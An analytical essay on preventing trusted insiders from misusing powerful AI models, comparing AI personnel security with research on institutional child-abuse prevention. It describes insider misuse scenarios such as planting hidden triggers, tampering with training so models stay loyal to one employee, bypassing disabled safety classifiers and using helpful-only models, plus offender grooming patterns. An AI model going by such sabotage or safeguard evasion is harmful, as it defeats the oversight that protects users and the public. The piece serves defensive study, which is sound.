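# Designing organisations to resist trusted insiders misusing powerful AI tools

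## What counts as misuse of AI by a trusted insider

A trusted insider is a person whom an organisation has given access to something valuable or dangerous, and who could betray that trust. Bank clerks, hospital pharmacists and intelligence officers are all trusted insiders, and protecting organisations against the few who betray them is called personnel security. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) now have trusted insiders too, some of whom can run non-public versions of AI models that find flaws in software or answer questions about dangerous viruses.

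*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can offer people who work with AI, defines an insider more narrowly as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". An organisation trusts someone by giving them access to things it values, such as data, money, other people or its reputation. The insider exploits that access, or intends to, in ways that could cause harm, whether or not harm results.

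On this definition most employees are not insiders. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises British organisations on personnel security, used a similar definition for years but dropped it in May 2023. It now defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, and calls those who are likely to do harm an "insider threat". Martin and Mercer object that this makes everyone an insider. But the wide sense is more useful for designing safeguards, because a rule about who may use a model has to apply before anyone knows which user will abuse it. Martin and Mercer's wording is still a good description of the betrayal itself. Some authors also call AI systems insiders, including Martin and Mercer, and Pistillo, Stix and colleagues in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), but the subject here is people.

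### Who the insiders are

A developer is an organisation that builds and trains AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A deployer gives its own staff an AI system to use, usually one that another organisation built. Both have insiders, the most obvious being a developer's salaried researchers and engineers.

Trusted insiders can include large numbers of people outside the payroll, such as contractors. Anthropic uses blocking classifiers, separate programs that read its models' requests and answers and stop those they rate as dangerous. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms through which Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and outside vendors vetted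 them. The 50,000 figure counts people with access and the 133 million figure counts ordinary exchanges, so neither is evidence that anybody asked for a weapon.

Executives are insiders too, even though the security staff answer to them. Martin and Mercer list authority over others among the things that make insiders dangerous, along with legitimate access and knowledge of how the organisation protects itself.

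Trusted insiders also include employees of customers with special access. Anthropic decided not to put its model Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because of its skill at breaking into software. It instead offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that restrict its use to cybersecurity. An engineer at one of these organisations may therefore have access to a model the public cannot use, without ever having worked for Anthropic. Unauthorised people can also gain this kind of access. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

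Most insiders probably work for deployers. According to Pistillo and colleagues, GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users.

### Misuse, theft, sabotage, leaks and mistakes

Capability misuse means using an AI model's abilities for a harmful or forbidden purpose. The model stays where it is and may work exactly as its makers intended. Writers on AI security often discuss capability misuse together with several other kinds of damage an insider can do.

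One form of misuse is theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Another form is sabotage, in which an insider corrupts the training data or plants a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers both, and notes that insiders, unlike outsiders, already have valid credentials and don't need to break in. The cases it documents are thefts of secrets. For example, US prosecutors charged a Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China.

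*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) draws the same lines. It separates theft of weights and sabotage of AI research from what it calls direct catastrophic misuse, the use of a developer's internal models for bioweapons, large cyberattacks and other widespread harm. That high threshold makes sense in a guide to reporting to regulators, but it is too narrow as a definition of misuse. An employee who uses an internal model to dig up a colleague's medical history causes no catastrophe, but still wrongs the colleague and uses the model for something the organisation did not grant access for.

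Leaking means passing on information that the organisation wanted to keep private, such as source code, plans or internal messages. It may or may not be wrong, and it need not involve an AI model.

Carelessness is harder to classify, because official definitions of insider risk tend to include it. NPSA's *insider risk mitigation digital learning* counts accidents and mistakes among insider events, and the American definitions that Pistillo and colleagues collect cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". A careless engineer can do as much damage as a malicious one, but the remedies differ. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes controls, then still being built, to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than usual. Safer defaults of this sort help people who would otherwise have made a mistake, but someone who wants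 the weaker protections will look for a way round them.

The same document shows why theft and misuse need separate treatment. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. These steps make the weights harder to steal, but they don't stop an employee from typing a harmful request into a model they are allowed to use and reading the answer.

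### Why insiders can do more than the public

Developers use their strongest models themselves before they sell them, if they sell them at all. According to the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model, an early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. In Anthropic's tests, the model could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the makers of the software do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. For six weeks, people inside the company could therefore use an unannounced tool that could break into other people's computers. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it opened the model to widespread internal use, but the purpose was to check that the model itself would not damage the company's systems, not to assess what staff might do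 with it.

The length of this head start varies. Delaney and colleagues put it at about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and find evidence of only three weeks of testing for GPT-5. Sometimes it has no planned end. SiliconANGLE reports in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed a model in August 2026 that is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The Next Web adds that the company has no plans to release it.

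Insiders may also have access to a helpful-only model, a version without the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a model that always complies with the user, and reports that developers commonly experiment with such versions in their research. Developers have good reason to keep one, because a model that refuses to answer reveals little about how much it could help someone grow a virus. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of this kind. But whoever runs such a trial has access to a model that will not refuse harmful requests.

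Some versions of a model fall between the helpful-only model and the public product, with only some of the filters removed. *Behold Mythos!* explains that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model, except that Fable 5, the version for general use, does not respond to requests about security, biology or chemistry. Anthropic's partners and outside testing organisations use Mythos 5 without the safeguards against cyberattacks. Stix and colleagues conjectured in April 2025, when outsiders knew very little about internal practice, that there would also be pressure to weaken safeguards inside a developer, because safeguards often make a model less capable and a company has less reputation to lose over a version that no customer sees. The 2026 disclosures bear this out at least for Anthropic, the developer whose internal practice is best known.

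The last advantage is access to the systems and data around the model. A member of the public uses a chat window, while an employee may run the same model with access to the company's code, training systems and security controls. Delaney and colleagues add that outsiders scrutinise these internal uses very little. For a deployer's staff, this access is usually the main advantage. A police force or hospital may use an ordinary commercial model, but the model can search records that are not open to the public.

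None of this makes an insider more dangerous for every purpose. Someone who wants to write a fraudulent email, for example, gains almost nothing from a secret model. Delaney and colleagues therefore ask developers to show how much risk an internal model adds to what publicly available systems already make possible. That is a sensible way to decide where to focus safeguards, but it does not settle whether an act is misuse, since a person can betray an employer's trust with a tool anyone can buy.

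### Four test cases

Suppose an employee of a developer uses an internal model to track a former partner. The model combines photographs, posts and public records to work out the person's address and daily routine. The employee was authorised to use the model, but not for this purpose. This is a clear case of capability misuse, even though the employee did not steal weights or tamper with anything, and it would still be one if a public model could have done the same. The victim is outside the organisation and has no way of knowing that a model was involved.

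A safety tester is a harder case because the tester's job is to ask for dangerous things. For example, a tester might be assigned to find out whether a helpful-only model will explain how to make a pathogen more infectious. The assignment ends on a Friday, but the account still works on Monday and the tester keeps asking. Martin and Mercer describe the general pattern, known as privilege creep, in which people keep access rights from roles they have left. The questions may be word for word the same as before, but the tester no longer has permission, colleagues no longer review the answers, and the tester is still collecting knowledge that could do great harm. That is capability misuse under the "forbidden" half of the definition, even if the motive is curiosity. It would be carelessness if nobody had told the tester that the work was over. A reader would need to know who had which assignment,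 and until when, to tell these situations apart in the transcripts.

An executive might order engineers to alter a model for private advantage, for instance so that it steers customers towards companies in which the executive holds shares. Stix and colleagues mention a more extreme version, in which a rogue employee tampers with training so that successive generations of models stay loyal to that employee. An executive does not need to tamper in secret, and can simply give an instruction. Altering the model is a kind of sabotage, since it spoils the model for everybody else, and using the altered model to enrich the executive is capability misuse. "Forbidden" must therefore mean outside the purposes that the law, the organisation's published policies and its board have set for the model. If it meant "forbidden by one's superiors", the person at the top could never misuse anything. Engineers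 who carry out the order take part in the betrayal only if they know its purpose.

The last case is a researcher who finds that a safety monitor does not work and tells an outside evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models independently. This is not capability misuse, because the researcher has shared information about a danger and has not used the model to do anything harmful. Whether it was an improper leak depends on what the researcher disclosed, what they had promised to keep confidential, and whether the law protects such reports. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that OpenAI fired the three over an accusation of this general kind.

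Some definitions of insider risk would still cover this researcher. Martin and Mercer count reputation among the things an insider can harm, and reporting a broken monitor may well harm it. Pistillo and colleagues note that the usual American definitions count harm even if the insider believes the act is righteous. A government that guards military secrets may want a definition that broad. For misuse of AI it would be self-defeating, because an organisation often learns of misuse only when a colleague speaks up, and people will report fewer dangers if they risk being treated as a threat for doing so. If the researcher had sent the evaluator a copy of the weights without permission, that would count as misuse, because it would be theft whatever the motive.

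### Why compare this with child protection

Institutional safeguarding, like personnel security, deals with people who abuse a position of trust. It covers the policies and practices organisations use to protect children or vulnerable adults from abuse, including abuse by staff and volunteers. Researchers in the field study how such people use the access an organisation gave them, which features of a school, church or sports club make abuse easier, and which safeguards make it harder. Much of the evidence comes from public inquiries, such as the Royal Commission that Australia appointed in 2013 to examine how institutions had responded to child sexual abuse, and the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse in England and Wales, which published its final report in 2022. *Risk profiles for institutional child sexual abuse* (Kaufman, Erooga and colleagues, 2016), a review of more than 400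 documents for the Royal Commission, found that opportunities for abuse arise especially where an adult has access to children, privacy with them and authority over them. An AI insider can be in a similar position, with access to a powerful model, nobody watching, and sometimes authority over the people who should be checking on them. Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy", so it is worth drawing on a field with decades of research into betrayals of trust. The harms and settings are very different, however. Unlike an abused child, who witnessed the abuse and may one day report it, the victim of a misused model may never learn who was responsible.

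## How trusted adults exploit the access an organisation gives them

Schools, churches and clubs have often kept an abuser on the staff for many years. To find out why, researchers have interviewed people convicted of abusing children in institutions and reviewed court cases. They disagree about how many offenders took their jobs to reach children, which matters because employers can only screen for intentions that applicants already have. They agree more about the workplaces. Many had vague rules about contact with children or did not enforce the rules they had, and colleagues found innocent explanations for what they saw.

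### Offenders who seek access and offenders who take an opportunity

Kaufman and colleagues distinguish preferential offenders, who have a long-term sexual preference for children, from situational offenders, who usually have no consistent attraction to children but abuse them when their position gives them the opportunity. Not everyone with a sexual interest in children acts on it. Clinicians in Germany, for example, have worked with people who admitted to such an interest but had not abused a child. It is more useful for an employer to know whether offenders chose the job for the access it gave, but studies disagree widely on this.

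Leclerc and Cale (2015), in *Adult sex offenders in youth-oriented institutions*, report that 12 of 23 convicted Canadian men said they had chosen to work with young people to gain sexual access to them. They compare this with two British studies. In 2004 Sullivan and Beech studied 41 men, most of whom had worked in religious institutions. Fifteen per cent said they had chosen their profession specifically to abuse children, and another 42 per cent said this was part of their motivation. In 2012 Erooga, Allnock and Telford studied 19 men, none of whom admitted joining an organisation solely for that purpose. Just over half said they had not been aware of a sexual interest in children before they offended.

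Leclerc and Cale suspect that treatment explains part of the difference, because many of Sullivan and Beech's men were in treatment and had become more willing to talk. These men admitted to an average of 15 victims at their first assessment and 48 during treatment. This suggests that the answer "none" in the 2012 study is too low. But treatment may also distort memory, since a man who spends months going over his past may come to see a plan in what was once only a vague attraction to the work. Offenders also have a reason to understate their planning, because a man who says the opportunity simply arose sounds less culpable than one who admits to planning for years.

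Research on priests also conflicts. In one sample that Kaufman and colleagues cite, 69 per cent of the offenders had begun abusing children before they became priests. But *Context matters*, by Rayment-McHugh, McKillop and colleagues, cites research on the Catholic Church in which most of the priests who abused children did so more than a decade after ordination. The abuse typically coincided with a move to a parish residence, where they saw more of families and less of fellow priests who might have supervised them. A plan formed before ordination does not explain that timing well, but delay alone does not rule out a plan, since the 12 Canadians who had come for access still took a year and a half, on average, to commit a first offence.

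All of these studies depend mainly on people whom the authorities had caught. Childlight's *International Best Practice for Protecting Children from Child Sexual Abuse* (2025), a report by researchers at the University of New South Wales, includes an online survey of 1,939 Australian men that also reached men whom nobody had caught. The researchers counted men as offenders if they reported behaviour such as viewing abuse images or sexual interaction with a minor, and also reported either a sexual interest in children under 16 or a willingness to offend if they could stay anonymous. Of the 316 men whose jobs involved contact with children, 35 were offenders by this definition (11.1 per cent), compared with 3.8 per cent of the other men.

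The survey covered any job that involved contact with children, the offences could have taken place anywhere, and the result is based on only 35 men, so these figures do not mean that one in nine male childcare workers abuses the children in his care. The survey also cannot show whether men with a sexual interest in children sought out these jobs or whether the jobs gave them opportunities. Among men who worked with children, the offenders were more likely than the others to be over 55, to live with a wife or partner and to have a high household income, which counts against the idea that offenders look like misfits.

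An employer can try to turn away people who apply for a job because of the access it offers, but no interview will reveal an intention that the applicant does not yet have. If such a person later offends, something that happened after hiring must be part of the reason. Kaufman and colleagues found a few small studies that linked offending to confusion about one's role and to having nobody at work to talk to, although they think these conditions may only matter for people who are already predisposed to offend. At an AI developer, somebody might take a job to get access to a model that will answer questions about pathogens. The safety tester described earlier, who keeps asking such questions after the assignment has ended, may have had no such plan when they were hired.

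### Situational prevention

Situational prevention means reducing harm by changing the setting in which it happens, instead of trying to identify bad people. The criminologist Ronald Clarke set out the idea in a 1980 article. This approach assumes that offenders make choices, however hasty, and that their surroundings affect those choices. In a related theory published in 1979, Cohen and Felson argued that a crime occurs when a potential offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. A guardian is anyone who might notice and step in, such as a colleague or parent.

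Early versions of situational crime prevention took the offender's motive as given and tried to remove the opportunity. In the late 1990s Richard Wortley argued that a setting can also produce the motive, for example through social pressure or the impression that nobody minds. Cornish and Clarke replied to his criticism in 2003 with a table of 25 techniques under five headings. In 2006 Wortley and Stephen Smallbone discussed how these techniques might apply to child sexual abuse in organisations, public places and homes.

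*Child sexual abuse in youth-oriented organisations* (Leclerc, Feakes and Cale, 2015) used the same table to sort measures for schools, clubs and similar bodies. The first heading is increasing the effort an offence takes. A youth club might forbid private phone contact between staff and children, which makes it harder for an adult to build a relationship that nobody else knows about. The second is increasing the risk of detection. A school can install windows that overlook its corridors or lock unused rooms.

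Reducing provocations means removing features of a place that might arouse or encourage an offender. For instance, a sports club can give adults and children separate showers. Reducing rewards is harder to apply, and Leclerc and colleagues list no measure under it. *Best Practices for Prevention of Institutional Child Sexual Abuse and Exploitation* (Harris, Ogilvie and colleagues, 2025) offers one example, the secure handling of photographs and sensitive data. A childcare centre can control who opens its pictures of children, so that a would-be offender has less to take.

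The last heading is removing excuses. A code of conduct that forbids staff to take children home makes it hard for anyone who does so to claim a misunderstanding. Clear rules also help honest staff deal with awkward requests. One expert whom Harris and colleagues interviewed had wanted to go to a child's birthday party while working in a small, remote community. The expert asked the centre's director, and they agreed that the expert could attend but should not bring a present, because staff did not give presents to every child.

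These headings overlap a good deal. In their table, Leclerc and colleagues list staff supervision under the heading of increased risk, but in their discussion they say it fits best among measures that appeal to conscience, which come under removing excuses. The table is more useful for finding gaps than for explaining why each measure might work.

Harris and colleagues favour situational measures because they apply to every kind of offender and do not wrongly shut innocent people out of a job. An organisation can also adopt them before anybody has done anything suspicious. But an old building may need expensive alterations before people can see into its rooms. Offenders also adapt, and Kaufman and colleagues describe some who changed their methods or moved to another setting when their first approach did not work. A measure that covers only part of the organisation's activity may therefore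 shift the abuse elsewhere.

In a 2024 paper, Rayment-McHugh, Daryl Higgins and colleagues treat situational prevention as one of four strands of a broader approach they call contextual prevention. The term covers any effort to prevent abuse by changing something other than the potential offender or victim. The other three strands are tackling social conditions such as poverty and overcrowding, strengthening formal regulation, and designing buildings and public places to discourage crime. On this view, a window in a classroom door and a child protection law are both part of the context of abuse, but the window is much closer to the event.

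The broader approach helps explain why abuse is concentrated in some places. On Pitcairn Island in the Pacific, police arrested nearly half the male population in connection with child sexual abuse. Rayment-McHugh and colleagues think it implausible that so many highly motivated offenders happened to live in one small community. They point instead to a culture of male entitlement, to girls who did not believe they could prevent the abuse, and to early warnings that people ignored. Although an isolated island is an extreme example, it shows that safeguards that look adequate from outside can fail because of local norms.

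The same paper explains why a colleague in the room may fail to prevent harm. A guardian has to be available, be willing to watch, know the setting well enough to recognise that something is wrong, and act. Staff in youth organisations may not recognise the signs, or may each assume that someone else is responsible. An AI company could have the same problem if the person reviewing an unusual request does not understand what the model's answer would make possible. Rayment-McHugh and colleagues drew their framework from existing literature and did not test it. Higgins was also a consultant on the review by Kaufman and colleagues, so the agreement between the two works is not fully independent.

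### What 23 convicted men reported

The papers by Leclerc and Cale and by Leclerc and colleagues use data from the same 23 men. All had admitted to committing a sexual offence against someone under 18 during paid or voluntary work in Canada. Eight had worked in sport and five in schools, one of them as a bus driver. The others included foster carers, youth centre workers and men involved in scouting.

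Benoit Leclerc recruited the men in 2002 through the Canadian prison service and treatment centres in Quebec. In a private office, those who agreed to take part filled in a questionnaire about what they had done before, during and after their offences. Leclerc stayed to help with any question they did not understand. The men received nothing in return. In three open questions, he asked for their advice on prevention: how to recognise a potential offender in a recruitment interview, what rules an organisation should adopt, and what parents could do.

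The 12 men who had sought access to children spent an average of 512 days in an institution before their first offence there, with a range from one day to five years. They had spent an average of 16.2 years in institutions before anybody caught them, with a range from one year to 47. Leclerc and colleagues later quote the 16-year average without saying that it comes from only these 12 men. Across the whole group, the average age was 22 at the first sexual offence and 42 at the first arrest for one. The group reported 492 victims in total.

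Some, including Leclerc and Cale, find hope in the 512-day average because it suggests that an organisation has time to notice that something is wrong. The average also suggests that a short probationary period offers little protection. A manager who watches a new worker closely for six months and then relaxes would have seen nothing conclusive in many of these cases. With a sample this small, however, a few very long delays can raise the average considerably.

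Only five of the 23 men said they had abused a child on the institution's premises, while more than half had used their own homes. Most of the institutions did not have children staying overnight, which limited the opportunities for abuse there, but they had also given these men a relationship with a child and then paid little attention to where it continued. Leclerc and Cale recommend that organisations restrict when staff can take children off-site, and that parents collect their children instead of relying on staff to drive them home.

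When the men suggested rules for organisations, 15 said that a child should never be alone with an adult. No more than two supported any other rule, such as closing off hidden areas or forbidding staff to take children home. The men had mostly offended elsewhere, so their focus on the organisation's own premises is odd. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that measures on the premises may help to reveal the manipulation that comes before abuse, as well as the abuse itself. This is plausible, but the questionnaire did not test it.

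The most common advice on recruitment, given by eight men, was to check criminal records. Yet only five of the 23 had a previous arrest for a sexual offence, so record checks would have missed most of the group. Six men said parents should talk to their children about sexuality and abuse. Three advised parents to be wary of adults in general, but Leclerc and colleagues disagreed because this could lead parents to treat every friendship between an adult and a child as unhealthy.

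Offenders know things about their crimes that nobody else can, but they are not necessarily experts on prevention. The men described events from years or decades earlier, and some may have lied to protect themselves. Organisations may already have tried some of their ideas without success. Leclerc and colleagues call the resulting measures "hypothetical at best". The greatest problem is that the sample excludes men who were never caught, who may have used different methods, and men whom a safeguard deterred from offending at all. The 16-year average is therefore reliable evidence that detection can fail badly, but it does not show how long the typical offender goes unnoticed.

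### Grooming of the organisation

In work on child abuse, grooming usually means preparing a child for abuse and discouraging the child from telling anyone. Kaufman and colleagues define it more widely to include preparing the other adults and the surroundings. Grooming of the organisation targets colleagues, managers and parents. The offender wins their trust and gradually weakens the rules, so that these adults interpret warning signs charitably or do not recognise them.

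Several of the experts whom Harris and colleagues interviewed thought that organisations look for grooming in the wrong place. "Grooming the child is almost like the last part of the process," one of them said. By then the offender may already have a reputation as a generous colleague who helps families and stays late. Parents who trust the institution may also trust the people who work there. A character reference from an admirer provides very little information about risk. Another expert went further and called character references evidence of grooming, which is too sweeping because most people with good references have earned them.

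Psychologists call the tendency to let one good quality influence the judgement of everything else about a person the halo effect. Childlight cites research that applies it to abuse in institutions, where a person's standing in the community led others to overlook or explain away the signs. Kaufman and colleagues describe a similar pattern in primary schools, where offenders were often popular teachers, some of whom had won awards. Colleagues who believe a complaint against such a person must also accept that they have misjudged somebody they admire, perhaps for years.

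Leclerc and colleagues note that staff may also be reluctant to report a colleague they know well, and that some offenders have moved between organisations without anybody telling the authorities. Staff can stay silent without being corrupt. Childlight found that they may also do so because they are unsure of what they saw, or because they wrongly believe they need proof before reporting it.

Organisations made this easier when they had no clear boundaries. Many of the men in the 2012 British study said that nobody had discussed the treatment of children in their recruitment interviews. Their employers seldom spelled out how staff should relate to children, or did not enforce the rules they had set. A colleague who saw one of these men spending time alone with a favourite child could not point to a broken rule and could only question his motives, which is a much more serious thing to do to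 a co-worker.

Motives are also hard to judge from behaviour. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that an adult who enjoys rough play with children is usually just playing, but they become concerned when the adult carries on after a child or a colleague has asked them to stop. Leclerc and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about recruitment. Preferring children's company to adults' can be a warning sign, but people who work with children need to like being with them.

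Hindsight can distort this research. Investigators who already know that a man abused children can easily interpret every kindness as part of a plan, but a situational offender may have earned his colleagues' trust honestly before abusing it. For prevention the difference matters little, because the trust protects him either way. In an AI company, a senior researcher with an excellent record might ask for an exception to an access rule and get it with little scrutiny. The exception would allow the same things whether or not the researcher had built that reputation in order to get it.

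### Image offences in institutions

The nearest case in this literature to the misuse of an AI model is offending that involves child sexual abuse images. In *Child sexual abuse material in child-centred institutions*, Krone, Spiranovic and colleagues (2020) consider the possibility that people will commit these offences within institutions that serve children. They criticise Australia's Royal Commission for failing to address it. They argue that institutions should use situational prevention against such offences as part of their wider efforts to prevent abuse, but accept that this would not be straightforward.

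Their argument assumes that image offences depend heavily on the situation, more than on any existing readiness to offend sexually against children. If so, screening would miss many potential offenders, and restricting equipment and networks could substantially reduce offending. Childlight's survey cannot settle whether the assumption is right, because it counted men who viewed abuse images as offenders only if they also reported a sexual interest in children or a willingness to offend. It therefore excluded men who viewed images but reported neither, the group that best fits the assumption.

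An employee who views abuse images on a work computer resembles the employee in the earlier example who uses a model to track a former partner. Both use their employer's equipment to harm somebody who may be far away and unknown to the organisation. Windows and open doors do little to prevent this, because a colleague across the room sees only a person at a screen. However, a school or childcare centre can forbid staff to view abuse images because none of them needs to, while an AI developer cannot forbid all dangerous requests because its safety testers have to make them.

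Images have also exposed abuse that organisations missed. Childlight reviewed seven cases in childcare settings in five countries, and in several of them police discovered the abuse while investigating online material. Robert M., a childcare worker in Amsterdam, abused at least 87 children. A mother had raised concerns about him in 2008, but the childcare centre and the local police dismissed them. He was arrested in 2010, after American investigators noticed a Dutch toy in a recording, the Dutch authorities broadcast censored pictures, and a grandfather recognised his grandchild's babysitter.

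In the Australian case of Timothy Doyle, the employer's response to a complaint removed him from its premises but did not end the danger to other children. A parent reported in late 2018 that a child had disclosed abuse. The childcare service held an internal investigation and issued a prohibition notice, and Doyle resigned in January 2019. Childlight found no public evidence that anyone told the police or child protection authorities at the time. More than a year later, federal police investigating another person found a memory stick that led them to Doyle. They linked him to 30 victims, 16 of them from the centre where he had worked.

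Childlight chose these cases to illustrate failures and drew on court and media records, so they are not a representative sample. Still, it is worrying that people with no connection to the workplace so often discovered the abuse. They could do so because the offenders had left recordings that other people found. Abuse that leaves no images cannot be discovered this way, and may be less likely to be discovered at all.

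### What the Queensland experts recommended

After a former Queensland childcare worker was sentenced in 2024 for offences against dozens of children, the state's Family and Child Commission asked Harris and colleagues for a report on the best ways to prevent abuse in institutions. The Commission published it in December 2025. The researchers approached 117 people with experience in the field and interviewed 49 of them (30 women and 19 men), including police officers, lawyers, childcare educators, and clinicians who had treated victims or offenders. Almost all the interviewees had at least 18 years' experience.

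The interviews lasted about an hour each, and the questions varied with the person's profession. The researchers grouped recurring ideas from the transcripts into six themes. The first was the need to reform early childhood education, where low pay and high turnover make it hard to keep good staff. The second was situational prevention. The third was stronger regulation, including better information sharing between agencies and less reliance on the Blue Card, Queensland's clearance for people who work with children. The other three were an organisational culture that takes safeguarding seriously, education for children and adults, and a fast and careful response to allegations.

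The researchers also drew up 23 recommendations and sent them to the same experts, 46 of whom replied. Each could endorse any number of recommendations and then divide 100 points among them. This is a short version of the Delphi method, in which experts give their views anonymously and can revise them after seeing what the group has said. Six recommendations passed the 75 per cent threshold for consensus that the researchers had set in advance. Designing environments to reduce opportunities for abuse received the most points (382), followed by clear, confidential reporting channels (305). The other four were rigorous reference checks, random compliance checks, laws on sharing information and a national code of conduct.

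Better pay and conditions for childcare staff fell below the threshold, with only 70 per cent of the experts endorsing the idea, but it received 294 points, the third-highest total, so its supporters evidently thought it very important. A rule that staff should never be alone with a child, "no exceptions", also fell below the threshold. Only 37 per cent endorsed it, even though most of the 23 Canadian offenders had recommended something close to it. Three of the 46 experts wanted to ban men from the profession.

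The concern about pay also applies to safeguards that depend on staff numbers. Regulations require a minimum number of adults for a given number of children, partly for safety. A centre that cannot find enough good applicants may meet the requirement by hiring people it would otherwise have rejected. One expert joked that the hiring test was "have you got a blue card and a heartbeat?"

The high ranking for situational prevention calls for some caution. The researchers sometimes interpreted the interviews through the ideas of situational prevention, so its emergence as a theme is not surprising. The top recommendation also covered sightlines, open spaces, cameras and written procedures together, so an expert who favoured only one of these could easily have endorsed the whole. The researchers did not check the experts' factual claims. All the experts lived in Australia, and none identified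 as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander.

Several of the experts also worried that the case behind the review was too unusual to be a good guide. It involved very young children and offences over many years in more than one jurisdiction. One complained that discussions of best practice start from the worst case, when people should be asking, "What's the most likely scenario?" Harris and colleagues agree that rules aimed only at prolific, highly motivated offenders would not address more common forms of abuse. AI developers that plan only for catastrophic misuse may likewise fail to address more common misuse.

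## When a safeguard from one field works in another

The Queensland experts were advising childcare centres and schools. Anyone who wants to apply their advice to an AI developer has to argue that safeguards work for reasons that hold in both places. The argument goes like this:

1. Safeguards reduce abuse in institutions.
2. They do so by changing who has access to children, what other people can see, or how people respond to a concern.
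3. Misuse of AI by insiders also depends on access, visibility and response.
4. The same safeguards should therefore reduce misuse of AI.

A safeguard from one field works in another only if it also changes access, visibility or response there. A classroom window, for example, would do little in an office where people work at screens, because someone looking in could not easily see what they were doing.

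### Trials of safeguards

The research group Giving Evidence, working with Monash University and the Centre for Evidence and Implementation, has mapped the studies of what works against child maltreatment in institutions. *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment* (Finch, Featherston and colleagues, 2021) describes the final version of the map, which includes only systematic reviews and studies with a credible comparison group. It contains 59 completed studies, three still under way and 11 reviews. The total of 73 is very few for a problem that has led to national inquiries in several countries.

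Most of the studies tested lessons that teach schoolchildren to recognise sexual abuse and protect themselves. Only six tested a measure aimed solely at staff or other adult carers. None took place mainly in a sports club, religious organisation, holiday camp, detention centre or clinic. Finch and colleagues also checked 49 reports of completed randomised trials for bias and rated none as low-risk, often because the researchers had not explained how they assigned participants to groups.

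*Institutional Responses to Child Abuse* (Fiennes, 2020) summarises a slightly earlier version of the map and is blunter about the gaps. Fiennes found no studies of recruitment practices, structures for reporting disclosures or whistle-blowing procedures, although she suspects that many organisations rely on them. Seven studies looked at safeguarding practice within organisations, but they measured things such as teachers' confidence and the number of cases registered with the authorities. Only ten completed studies of any kind measured whether maltreatment had occurred, usually by asking children. Most trials followed people for about six months at most.

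Because of these gaps, a security manager who borrows reference checks or a whistle-blowing procedure from child protection is adopting a safeguard that has not been shown either to work or to fail. *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse* (Price, Moritz and colleagues, 2025) still described some educational and community programmes as showing signs of promise, and only for what people learn from them.

The trial closest to the problem of abusive staff tested the Good School Toolkit in Uganda, a whole-school programme of training and activities for head teachers, administrators, teachers and pupils. Fiennes reports that it cut the share of pupils who had experienced violence from staff in the previous term from 80 to 60 per cent. That is a large effect by the standards of this research, but Finch and colleagues judge the reports of the trial to be at high risk of bias. The result is also weak evidence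 about staff who hide what they do, because violence experienced by four in five pupils was hardly hidden.

### Abuse across generations

Surveys of adults offer another kind of evidence, because people of different ages grew up under different safeguards. *Child sexual abuse by different classes and types of perpetrator* (Mathews, Finkelhor and colleagues, 2023) analysed telephone interviews with 8,503 Australians aged 16 and over. Interviewers asked them whether they had been sexually abused before the age of 18, and by whom. "Institutional caregivers" in the table include clergy, teachers and sports coaches.

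| Adults responsible | Respondents aged 45 and over | Aged 25–44 | Aged 16–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional caregivers | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Parents, relatives and carers at home | 8.5% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Other adults the child knew | 8.3% | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| Adults the child did not know | 4.6% | 5.5% | 4.4% |

Reported abuse by adults in institutions was about four-fifths lower in the youngest group than in the oldest. Abuse by family members and by other known adults fell by about half, even though no employer's safeguards apply inside a family home. Something in the wider society was therefore reducing abuse by adults, and it probably explains part of the fall in institutions too. An additional effect from safeguards could explain why the fall in institutions was steeper, but so could children spending less time in risky institutions. Mathews and colleagues note that attendance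 at religious institutions has dropped over several decades.

Other possible causes include public inquiries, media coverage, school lessons and laws that require professionals to report abuse. The timing gives little support to the idea that the most recent reforms caused the decline. Everyone in the middle group had turned 18 by about 2014, so the fall from 2.8 to 1.2 per cent came before the Royal Commission published its final report in 2017. The later fall to 0.5 per cent was not statistically significant.

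The survey's participation rate was only 14 per cent, though the researchers found no evidence that this had biased the sample. Some older people may have forgotten abuse, in which case the true fall was larger than the table shows.

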